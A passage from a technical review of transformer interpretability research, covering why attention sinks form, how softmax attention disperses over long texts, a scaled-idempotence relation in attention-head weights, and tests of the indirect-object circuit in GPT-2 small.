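4. Place each token of such a pair before the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But the OV part has nearly erased both tokens, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the single vector that it writes for the trigger.
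5. The actual outputs can therefore differ only along one direction. There are at least two content entries, so the pair can be chosen to differ in an entry that does not lie along that direction. The model then can't produce both correct outputs, which contradicts the assumption of an arbitrarily small loss.

For positions after the trigger, Ran-Milo first shows that the head must give the trigger very little weight. When the trigger comes second, the correct output is the trigger's own vector, so the OV part must write a vector of length at least $1-2\eta$ for the trigger. Later tokens can give the trigger a weight of at most $4\eta/(1-2\eta)$, which is about 0.04 for a loss of 0.01. Moving the trigger to the end of the sequence then reduces this case to the previous one.

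The result for several layers is weaker. If the trigger is in the third position or later, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one layer has a non-trigger position after the start where the weight on the start token is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Most positions and most layers could still have no sink.

The proof concerns the second position, where a token can attend only to the start token or to itself. If its attention weight on itself is at least $\varepsilon$ in each of $D$ layers, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the original token passes through all of them. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and four layers, this lower bound is $10^{-8}$. The argument therefore works for deep models only if the loss is extremely small.

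### Removing the sink

If softmax forces the sink to form, a head whose weights need not add up to 1 should be able to work without a sink. Ran-Milo proves this with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. The head then divides the scores by the number of tokens after the start token to get the weights. In the constructed head, the trigger gives a score of 0 to the start token and 1 to every other token. In the example above, the weights at the trigger are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which give the exact average. At all other positions, every score is 0, so the output is also zero.

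This construction shows a sink-free solution exists, and Ran-Milo's experiments show that training can produce one. Ran-Milo trained the models on 16-token sequences until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01. In the one-layer softmax model, every non-trigger position gave nearly all its attention to the start token, with almost no variation across 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU model was about as accurate and gave the start token almost no attention.

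Ran-Milo also tested models with several heads per layer and a residual stream, which the theorems do not cover. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all heads had strong sinks. In one with four layers of four heads, at least one head in the last layer had no sink, although others in the network did. No sinks formed in the ReLU versions of either model.

Changing softmax attention has also prevented sinks in larger models. Guo and colleagues cite *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), in which replacing softmax with a sigmoid function prevented sinks in models with up to 1 billion parameters. The sigmoid gives each token a weight independent of the others. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that scales the output of softmax attention based on the current token. Gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks.

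The gated models still use softmax, so their attention weights add up to 1, but a gate close to zero can bring a head's output close to zero wherever the head attends. Softmax therefore makes a sink necessary only if the head has no other way to produce a near-zero output. For this reason, Ran-Milo expects that penalising attention to the start token could make a softmax model worse at such tasks, or lead it to create a similar sink elsewhere, whereas gates address the cause.

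A toy task studied by Guo and colleagues shows why the random content in Ran-Milo's task matters too. Most tokens in the toy task follow fixed transition probabilities, but after any of three trigger tokens, the model has to copy the token before the trigger. An MLP learns the transition probabilities and a single head does the copying, so the head should contribute nothing on ordinary tokens. Guo and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version, some of the best possible solutions have no strong sink. The start token's value vector can cancel the combined contribution of the other tokens because the analysis assumes that each token occurs equally often in every text. No fixed vector can do this in Ran-Milo's task, where the content varies at random. Real text also varies, so exact cancellation is implausible there, but neither proof covers real text.

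### A limit on attention in long texts

The dispersion theorem concerns texts that keep getting longer. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention weights must spread out, or disperse, if the attention scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose a head's highest and lowest scores for $n$ tokens differ by at most $g$. One token's weight is greatest when it has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, so no weight can exceed

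$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

The paper uses the simpler bound $e^g/n$, which is nearly the same for very long texts but exceeds 1 for short ones, where it doesn't limit attention at all. With $g = 10$, the tighter bound is 0.957 for 1,000 tokens and 0.0216 for 1,000,000. The same head could therefore put almost all its attention on one token in a short article, but at most about 2% on any token in a text as long as several novels.

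Veličković and colleagues also proved that the scores in a standard transformer stay within fixed limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie in a bounded region. An MLP is a continuous function and maps one such region to another. Attention averages vectors, and an average can't lie outside the range of what it averages. The limits may widen from layer to layer, but they don't depend on the length of the text. So for any attention weight above zero, there is a text length beyond which no token can receive that much.

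The proof assumes that the head attends to the whole text and that its softmax has a fixed temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax. It therefore doesn't cover a head that attends to only the last 100 tokens. Unnormalised attention also avoids the problem, although Veličković and colleagues warn that it makes ranking items harder.

The practical effect depends on the size of the gap. When Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With a gap of 5.69, no token could receive more than 7% of a head's attention at that length. But the largest gap in Gemma 7B was 32.74, which would allow one token to receive 99% of the attention in a text of more than a trillion tokens, so the theorem holds for that head but doesn't restrict it in practice.

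In a simpler experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 70.1% on sets of 512 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew, as the theorem predicts, but some errors occurred because the wrong item received the highest score.

One remedy is to make the scores grow with the length of the text. Veličković and colleagues mention earlier proposals to multiply them by $\log n$. The gap then becomes $g\log n$, and since $e^{g \log n} = n^g$, the largest possible weight is

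$$\frac{n^{g}}{n^{g} + n - 1}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1 if $g$ is above 1 and 0 if $g$ is below 1. With a million tokens, it is 0.999 for a gap of 1.5 and 0.001 for a gap of 0.5. The theorem does not apply to such a model because the rescaling changes the temperature with length. The rescaling allows a head to focus sharply but doesn't ensure that it focuses on the right token.

Veličković and colleagues proposed lowering the temperature when a head's attention is widely spread. Without any retraining, this raised accuracy on sets of 512 items from 70.1% to 72.5%. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with the same method, the model did better on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. They describe the method as an ad hoc improvement to which the theorem still applies. The small gain without retraining is unsurprising, since lowering the temperature can't help if the head's highest score belongs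 to the wrong item.

### What happens to sinks in long texts

Sinks are an obvious place to look for dispersion, because a dormant head has to keep nearly all its weight on one token however many others arrive. Barbero and colleagues note in passing that mechanisms such as the apostrophe head must eventually disperse. The softmax formula tells us how quickly, by arithmetic that goes beyond what either proof states. For a sink to have weight $w$ among $n$ tokens, its score must satisfy

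$$s_{\text{sink}} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} e^{s_j}\Big) = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log(n-1)$$

The left-hand side is the sink's margin over the other tokens. Its second term is the log-mean-exp of their scores, a kind of average in which high scores count for more. A weight of 0.99 requires a margin of 11.5 for 1,000 tokens and 18.4 for 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3. The table also shows what happens if the margin stays at 11.5.

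| Tokens | Margin needed for a sink weight of 0.99 | Sink weight if the margin stays at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.09 |

This yields the testable prediction that, in a model with fixed weights, sinks will weaken as texts get longer unless the margin grows by the amounts in the table. The margin can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The largest gap measured in Gemma 2B was 14.78, so if the gap never exceeds that value, none of the model's heads could maintain a sink weight of 0.99 beyond about 26,500 tokens.

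*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* offers some indirect support for this. It found that the measured share of heads with sinks tends to fall as inputs get longer, and that the fall is clearer when the threshold for counting a head is higher. This fits the table, where a sink weight that starts at 0.99 soon drops below 0.95 but stays above 0.3 for much longer. A direct test would measure the margin in the same heads at several input lengths.

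A model could learn a larger margin, but probably not just by training for longer on texts of the same length. In Guo and colleagues' simplified analysis, the sink's score grows as half the logarithm of training time. Raising it by 6.9, the difference between the margins for 1,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, would take about a million times as much training. They also saw roughly logarithmic growth during part of the training of OLMo, an open language model, although they compared the sink's score with the ordinary average of the other scores.

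Training on longer texts seems more promising. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens, and many more in models trained on longer contexts with the same total amount of text. This is compatible with the finding that sinks weaken on longer inputs, because that finding compares inputs to the same model rather than models trained differently.

Even a large drop in sink weight may do little harm. If the remaining attention is spread over thousands of tokens, their average contribution may be almost the same in every text, and later layers could learn to compensate for it. Researchers could test this by ablating a normally dormant head on long texts and checking whether the model's predictions improve.

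### What data can and cannot refute

Experiments could refute the claim that heads in real models satisfy the assumptions of either theorem, but they could not refute the theorems themselves. If a model met all the assumptions of the sink theorem and had no sink, the proof or the measurement would have to contain a mistake. By contrast, results from new models could overturn the formula that predicts when induction heads form, or a curve fitted to attention at different distances.

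Ran-Milo's theorem for one layer closely fits the template for claims about heads. The population is every one-head softmax model with a loss of at most $\eta$, the prompts come from the task's distribution, and the rule selects the only head. The quantity is the lowest attention weight that any non-trigger position gives the start token, and its predicted value is 1. Unusually, whether a model belongs to the population depends on how well it performs the task, not on how it was trained.

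But the theorem's statement isn't enough to determine whether a particular model belongs to this population. Ran-Milo proves that a suitable $\eta$ exists but gives no formula for it, so we can't derive from the theorem how fast sinks strengthen as the loss falls. A model with a loss of 0.01 and a weight of 0.6 on the start token would not contradict the theorem.

The constants in the proof's intermediate bounds suggest that guaranteeing a weight of 0.99 on sequences of 16 tokens requires a loss of at most a few millionths. Training in the experiments stopped at errors just below one hundredth, so the strong sinks in those models are evidence that the result extends well beyond what the proof guarantees. A sharper proof might explain them, but for now the link between an ordinary level of loss and a strong sink has been observed but not proved.

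The theorem also applies to a real head only if that head does a job like the one in the theorem. The apostrophe head seems to, although it retrieves a particular token instead of averaging all of them. Ran-Milo expects the proof to carry over to such retrieval tasks but leaves a full treatment to later work. In a language model, other heads and MLPs can also correct a head's output, so it need not be exactly zero. Before applying the theorem to a particular head, one would have to measure how large an output the rest of the model can correct.

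The dispersion theorem is easier to apply because its bound is an explicit formula, which gives the largest possible weight from the gap and the number of tokens. Checking that a head obeys this bound tests only the measurements, since the bound follows from the definition of softmax. The useful empirical question is how the gap changes with length. The theorem guarantees only that the gap has some limit, so a head whose gap keeps growing up to a million tokens could stay sharp at all the lengths that matter in practice.

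### A correct prediction from an incorrect mechanism

An idealised theory can also predict a pattern correctly but be wrong about its cause. A 2026 forum post, *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, tested a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues that treats each token as a point on a sphere. At every layer, attention moves each point towards the points most similar to it. In this theory, the points provably merge into one eventually, and they are expected to form clusters first that last for many layers. The theory assumes that the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, which isn't true of any trained model.

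The post tested four sizes of GPT-2, one BERT model and two ALBERT models. ALBERT repeats the same layer many times, which makes it the closest match to the theory. The prompts included English prose, text in another language, code and mathematical notation. One measure was the share of token pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Clusters appeared in every trained model on every real prompt, and they persisted over several layers before merging. On long prompts, the share of similar pairs reached about 0.87 to 0.97 in GPT-2 small. An ALBERT model with random weights formed no such clusters, so they depend on training, not just the architecture.

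However, the proposed mechanism failed. In the theory, tokens only attract each other, so a quantity called the interaction energy must rise at every layer, but it fell at some layer for every model and prompt. The theory also predicts that clusters merge faster when the vectors have more entries, but the larger ALBERT model merged them more slowly than the smaller one. According to the post, the speed depended instead on how strongly the value matrix amplifies vectors, and a trained value matrix can also push tokens apart.

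The test of vector size used only one pair of models, and the post describes its measurements of how long clusters last as provisional. The falling energy is stronger evidence because it occurred in every model. These results do not refute the mathematics, because no trained model meets the assumption about the matrices, but they do show that finding the predicted clusters was not enough to confirm the explanation for them.

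The same caution applies to attention sinks, which have at least one other proposed explanation. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread further to other tokens when they removed the start token. This comparison doesn't isolate mixing, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. In their small models, for example, it sharply increased the loss.

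The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also mixes no tokens. The success of gates doesn't favour either explanation, because a closed gate both blocks a head's output and stops it from mixing tokens. The models trained on 128-token contexts are harder to explain by no-ops alone, because they had almost no sinks but a similar loss to models trained on longer contexts. Either their heads had something useful to write at most positions, or they output nothing in a way that Ran-Milo's task rules out. Ablating those heads one at a time, on prompts where they seem to have no function, would help distinguish these possibilities.

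## An algebraic relation in the weights of some heads

The claims so far concern what heads do while a model processes text. In *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, Feng and Li (2026) reported a regularity in the matrices that determine what a head writes, which anyone can check without running a model. In a small share of heads, applying the head's map twice has nearly the same effect as applying it once and multiplying the result by a constant.

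### Applying a head's map twice

The map is the head's OV part, which Feng and Li write as $T = OV^\top$. The value matrix $V^\top$ compresses a residual stream vector of length $d$ into $r$ numbers, and the output matrix $O$ expands them back into a vector of length $d$. In Mistral 7B, $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 128. Ignoring the rescaling that models apply to a head's input, a head that gives all its attention to a token with vector $x$ outputs $Tx$.

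Applying $T$ twice means treating $Tx$ as if it were a token's vector and working out what the head would write after reading it. An ordinary transformer never does this, because each head runs only once at each token. The calculation is just a way to study how a head's output relates to what the head can read. Feng and Li's claim about some heads is that

$$T^2 \approx \alpha T$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number for each head and doesn't depend on $x$. If the relation is exact and $\alpha$ is 1, the map is called idempotent. An example is the map that sets the third entry of a vector to zero. It turns (3, 4, 5) into (3, 4, 0), and applying it again changes nothing. "Scaled" idempotence also allows the second application to stretch, shrink or reverse the result.

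Writing out the square shows what the relation requires:

$$T^2 = O\,(V^\top O)\,V^\top$$

If the columns of $O$ and the columns of $V$ are each linearly independent, $T^2 = \alpha T$ holds exactly when $V^\top O = \alpha I$. The head compresses a token to $r$ numbers and computes its output from them. When this condition holds, compressing that output in the same way gives the same $r$ numbers, each multiplied by $\alpha$.

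### The closure score and its threshold

To measure how nearly a head satisfies the relation, Feng and Li use a score between 0 and 1:

$$P(T) = \frac{\langle T^2, T\rangle^2}{\|T^2\|^2\,\|T\|^2}$$

The product $\langle A, B\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results, and $\|A\|^2$ is $\langle A, A\rangle$. The score is therefore the squared cosine of the angle between $T$ and $T^2$, which is 1 if $T^2$ is an exact multiple of $T$ and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Three small diagonal matrices show how the score behaves.

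| $T$ | $T^2$ | $\langle T^2, T\rangle$ | $P(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 8 | 64 / (16 × 4) = 1 |
| diag(1, 2) | diag(1, 4) | 9 | 81 / (17 × 5) = 0.953 |
| diag(1, −1) | diag(1, 1) | 0 | 0 / (2 × 2) = 0 |

Feng and Li call a head strong if it scores at least 0.9, so diag(1, 2) would count as strong. But applying this matrix twice gives diag(1, 4), which does not equal $\alpha$ diag(1, 2) for any $\alpha$. The best choice of $\alpha$ is 1.8, which predicts diag(1.8, 3.6), so the first entry is 80% too large.

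Every matrix diag(1, $x$) with a positive $x$ scores at least 0.95. The 0.9 threshold is stricter with more directions, but still lenient. A map that stretches 128 perpendicular directions by amounts spread evenly from almost zero to some maximum would score 0.94. A head can therefore score above 0.9 without treating all directions alike. The threshold mainly rules out maps that reverse some directions about as strongly as they preserve others, or that swap directions with one another. Feng and Li present 0.9 as a convention and also report results for thresholds from 0.75 to 0.975.

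### A minority of heads in every model surveyed

Feng and Li scored all 15,936 heads in six models. As a control, they paired each head's output matrix with the value matrix of another head in the same layer. This keeps the same matrices but breaks the pairs that were trained together.

| Model | Heads | Median score | Heads at 0.9 or above | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 0.487 | 72 (7.03%) | 0.989 |
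| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.275 | 67 (5.82%) | 0.980 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,024 | 0.324 | 72 (7.03%) | 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1,600 | 0.525 | 128 (8.00%) | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.268 | 204 (3.98%) | 0.983 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6,016 | 0.279 | 338 (5.62%) | 0.989 |

No mismatched pair reached 0.75, and their median score was close to 0.0001 in every model, which is about what chance would produce. If $O$ and $V$ are unrelated, $V^\top O$ resembles a random matrix with $r^2$ entries, and its squared cosine with the identity matrix averages roughly $1/r^2$, or 0.00006 for $r = 128$. The control is convincing evidence that training coordinates a head's two matrices, but not that the relation is close to exact, because any substantial coordination would beat chance by a wide margin.

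The typical head also scores thousands of times higher than the controls. The strong heads are the upper end of a continuous range, so their number depends on the threshold chosen.

Because $P$ ignores scale, a head could score well even if applying $T$ a second time produced almost nothing. Feng and Li checked this by dividing the size of $T^2$ by the size of $T$. Among the 881 strong heads, the median ratio ranged from 0.032 to 2.51 depending on the model, and the lowest ratio for any head was 0.014. So $T^2$ is not zero for any of these heads, but in some models it is typically much smaller than $T$.

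In the three largest models, 69–76% of strong heads have a negative $\alpha$, which means that applying one of these heads a second time would reverse its first output. So strong heads are also not simply heads that copy what they read.

### Scrambling the orientation

A head's score might be high just because it writes into much the same directions that it reads from. To test this, Feng and Li separated this overlap from the rest of the map:

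$$T = Q_O K Q_V^\top, \qquad T^2 = Q_O\,(KDK)\,Q_V^\top$$

$Q_O$ contains perpendicular axes for the directions the head writes to, and $Q_V$ contains perpendicular axes for the directions it reads from. $D$ contains the cosines of the angles between these two sets of directions. $K$ determines which read direction the head sends to which write direction, with what sign and strength.

They then randomly reordered the axes on each side of $K$ and flipped some of their signs. This changes only the orientation and keeps the head's read and write directions, the angles between them and the strengths of the map (its singular values). For example, in two dimensions, flipping one sign turns diag(1, 1) into diag(1, −1). Both matrices have the same strengths and act on the same plane, but the score falls from 1 to 0.

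Feng and Li did this eight times for each of 7,304 heads in nine models. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.000104, and none of the 58,432 scrambled versions reached 0.85. The trained orientation scored higher for 98.64% of heads, and the share was almost the same after they excluded the strong heads. Using random rotations instead of reordering the axes gave nearly the same result.

This rules out overlap between the two sets of directions as a sufficient explanation. But Feng and Li only recalculated the score from a formula. They did not intervene on a working model or measure any effect on predictions. Also, once the directions, angles and strengths are fixed, only orientation could still matter.

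Their next experiment is more informative about why strong heads are rare. They kept the same properties fixed and searched for the orientation with the highest score. In a sample of heads chosen without regard to score, the median result was above 0.8 in each of the 268 layers, including the 82 with no strong head. Of the 291 sampled heads that the search could bring to at least 0.9, 87.3% scored below 0.9 as trained. Most heads could therefore satisfy the relation closely, but training leads only some of them to do so.

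### Heads that share values

In many recent models, several heads in a layer share one value matrix but have separate output matrices. For these heads, Feng and Li proved that one head's relation to itself determines how it combines with the others. Suppose heads $i$ and $j$ share $V$, and head $j$ satisfies the relation exactly with coefficient $\alpha_j$. Then $V^\top O_j = \alpha_j I$, and

$$T_i T_j = O_i\,(V^\top O_j)\,V^\top = \alpha_j\, O_i V^\top = \alpha_j T_i$$

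Applying head $j$'s map and then head $i$'s has the same effect as applying head $i$'s alone and multiplying the result by $\alpha_j$. Head $i$ doesn't have to satisfy the relation itself. The proof assumes only that $O_j$ and $V$ have independent columns, so the result holds for any weights that meet its conditions, trained or not.

No real head meets the conditions exactly, and a small error in head $j$ can become a large one if head $i$'s output matrix is much larger in some directions than in others. How closely the relation holds therefore has to be measured. Feng and Li took 406 strong heads from seven models and combined each with every head that shared its values, which gave 1,458 pairs. They calculated $\alpha_j$ from head $j$ alone. In the median pair, $\alpha_j T_i$ accounted for 91.3–93.6% of the squared size of $T_i T_j$, depending on the model.

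Fitting the best coefficient for each pair instead gave a median of 96–97% of $\alpha_j$, compared with only 1–5% for heads that did not share values. The heads in a group were not near-duplicates, since pairs of strong heads with shared values usually had a squared cosine between 0.3 and 0.5.

Feng and Li evaluated one of the seven models, Yi-1.5-6B, only after settling their definitions, and the results were similar (92.2% and 96%). This tested a prediction on a model they had not examined, but the prediction was not very risky because the algebra already guarantees the result for exact heads. The data could only show whether the errors grow when two different heads are combined, and in these models they mostly do not.

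### What weights can show about behaviour

A relation in the weights holds equally for prose, code and random tokens, because the weights don't change with the prompt. A claim about attention patterns would need separate evidence for each kind of text. But the prompt still affects which tokens a head attends to, so even a head with a high score may write almost nothing if it attends to the first token in most texts.

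The relation could also hold on average over all directions but fail for the few directions that a head's outputs usually take. Feng and Li tested for this in four models with four passages of 256 tokens each. They took each head's actual output, applied $T$ to it once more and measured the squared cosine between the two vectors. The model medians were 0.84–0.89 for high-scoring heads and about 0.012 for low-scoring heads in the same layers. The difference is large, but 1,024 tokens of Wikipedia text are a narrow sample. Feng and Li describe the result as a consistency check and say it doesn't show that a model's predictions depend on the relation.

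Other work has linked weights to behaviour more directly. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimated from the weights alone how strongly each head implements each of 20 chosen operations. In six models, the estimates correlated with the heads' outputs and were causally linked to the models' predictions.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured the match between the directions one component writes to and the directions another reads from. The resulting map shows which components could exchange information, but not which do so on a given text, so Wang tested it with ablations. Removing one group of heads that the map had identified, including five induction heads, eliminated 94.7% of in-context copying. Wang also used the map to find two directions in the residual stream. Deleting them removed 82–96% of induction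 ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

A recurring pattern in the weights may not be necessary for the behaviour that accompanies it. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Hengyu Li (2026; not Feng's co-author) examined the QK parts of heads in seven models. In models with rotary position embeddings, the strongest previous-token heads had QK parts that rotate vectors more than those of most other heads. In models that handle position differently, they rotated vectors less than most. Li then trained small two-layer models with penalties against such patterns. The models still learned induction, but took longer. The pattern therefore reflects how a given kind of model usually solves the problem, but other solutions are possible.

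In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), Li also found that summaries of a single head's weights or attention patterns explained almost none of the variation in how much ablating the head mattered in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Llama-3-8B. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on its connections to other components. The study didn't include Feng and Li's score, which might do better, though that score also describes each head in isolation.

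### How it fares as a law

*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) separates properties that hold for any weights from regularities that appear only in the models examined. The result for shared values is a property of the first kind. The presence of strong heads in trained models is a regularity, and it could become a law if it predicts what new models will contain.

In the template for claims about heads, the prompt regime can be left unrestricted, but the selection rule is harder to supply. If the rule picks heads that score at least 0.9, then a claim that these heads nearly satisfy the relation is circular. Feng and Li have no other rule that identifies them. The search for better orientations showed that the highest score a head could reach doesn't identify them either. Feng and Li also traced heads back through training and found that in OLMo 1B and Pythia 2.8B, future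 strong heads started with almost the same potential as the ordinary heads they were compared with. Because they labelled the heads by their final scores, this comparison can't show that anyone could have picked out the strong heads early.

A claim about whole models avoids the circularity. One version is that every pretrained language model with 1 billion to 235 billion parameters has some heads that score at least 0.9 and no mismatched pairs that do. A single model without strong heads would refute it. Feng and Li found strong heads in all twelve models they examined. Even if those models were independent, this result would occur about 5% of the time if only 78% of such models had strong heads.

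Predicting how many strong heads a model will have is harder. In the six models surveyed, 3.98–8.00% of heads are strong, but some other models in the paper fall outside that range. Granite 3.3 2B has 142 strong heads out of 1,280, or 11%, and Yi-1.5-6B has 34 out of 1,024, or 3%.

As of early October 2026, these results appear to have no published replication or criticism. A first replication could take little compute because it needs no prompts. Comparing the ten seeds of Pythia 410M, for instance, would show how much the share of strong heads varies between training runs that use the same recipe, although these models are smaller than any Feng and Li examined.

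Finding out whether the relation affects a model's performance would take more work. Scrambling a head's orientation in a running model would change all of the head's outputs, so a drop in performance would be weak evidence that the relation itself matters. A fairer test would make two separate changes to a head's weights, each altering its ordinary outputs by the same amount but only one destroying the relation, and compare their effects on the model's predictions.

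## When the prompts change

A relation in a head's weights is the same for every prompt, but what the head reads and writes depends on the prompt. A claim about a head's job can therefore fail on prompts that differ from the ones researchers used to identify that job, even if the model hasn't changed. The most closely studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John.

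### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification. One of their sentences is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them is 3.56. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that seven classes of heads carry out this procedure.

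| Heads | Where they attend in the example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
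| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found evidence for these roles by intervening on the model, working backwards from the output. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. This identified three name movers, which put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then used the same kind of patching to find the S-inhibition heads,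 and from those, the heads that detect the repeated name.

On its own, the circuit achieves 87% of the model's average logit difference. But a search for weak points found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest gap between their logit differences was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference, so the model must also use components outside the circuit.

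Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. In one such passage, the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes after John and Mary are introduced and before John gives away a bottle of milk. On prompts like this, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

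The prediction was right about the direction of the change, but the three-step procedure would drop both names, so it can't explain why the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three-quarters of cases. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". This could not happen in the original sentences, so the analysis did not cover it.

### Failures that an average can hide

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the worst cases in three published circuits. It pairs each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which gives a million pairs. For each pair, it runs the circuit on the clean prompt and gives everything outside the circuit its activity from the corrupted prompt. It measures the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities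 and the circuit's, which is zero if the two are identical.

| Circuit | Task | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives the object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Name the next parameter in a description of a Python function | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Complete a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The prompts on which the indirect-object circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant on most prompts but become active when the object is romantic. This is plausible, given that one head in Llama 2-7B is active on code and dormant on prose, but they did not identify the components. Their prompts included only eight objects, so the circuit might do just as badly on other objects.

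The greater-than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. As one would expect, it diverged most from the model on prompts with a year such as 94, which leaves few later years in the century.

These tests were harsher than the original ones because the corrupted prompts could differ in object and place as well as names. Some of the divergence may therefore reflect information about the object or place that the circuit was never meant to carry. The failures were concentrated on particular objects, which is more informative than the averages because the object has no role in the account of the circuit.

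Sampling can also support a claim about most prompts instead of the average prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that with 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. This guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples came from.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether circuits meet strict criteria on the tasks for which researchers proposed them. They used three tests:

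- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about half the time (between 40% and 60% in their main test).
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added for comparison.

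Two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers passed all three tests, which suggests that circuits can meet the criteria. Of the four circuits discovered in trained models, an induction circuit in a toy transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three.

The failures are stronger evidence than the passes, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real problem.

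The indirect-object circuit was still significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But removing about 20% of its edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, caused little loss. So even on the original prompts, the published list of edges is only one approximate description of what the model does.

### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

One reason a single circuit fits imperfectly may be that the model handles different versions of the task differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt.

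The method starts with a head that attends strongly from one token to another. It splits the attention score into contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction of the head's QK part. It then removes the most important contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that sent them. It needs only a single run of the model and no second prompt.

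Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings, then clustered the circuits by how many signals each pair shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters according to whether the recipient's name came first or second. In Pythia 160M, they formed more and smaller clusters according to wording. The GPT-2 small result alone would suggest that wording hardly matters, which is not true of Pythia 160M.

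The clusters in GPT-2 small differ in the information that reaches head 9.9, one of the three name movers (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find the name and copy it. When the recipient comes first, this mark can't identify the right name, and head 9.9 still copies the recipient's name but relies on more general cues about parallel structure to find it.

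The descriptions of these cues are less certain than the clusters, which do not depend on them. A language model wrote the descriptions, and another check tested whether they fit a signal's strongest examples better than random text. Descriptions passed for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had also found subtle differences in GPT-2 small's circuit when the first two names swapped places, although it agreed closely with the original account of the heads.

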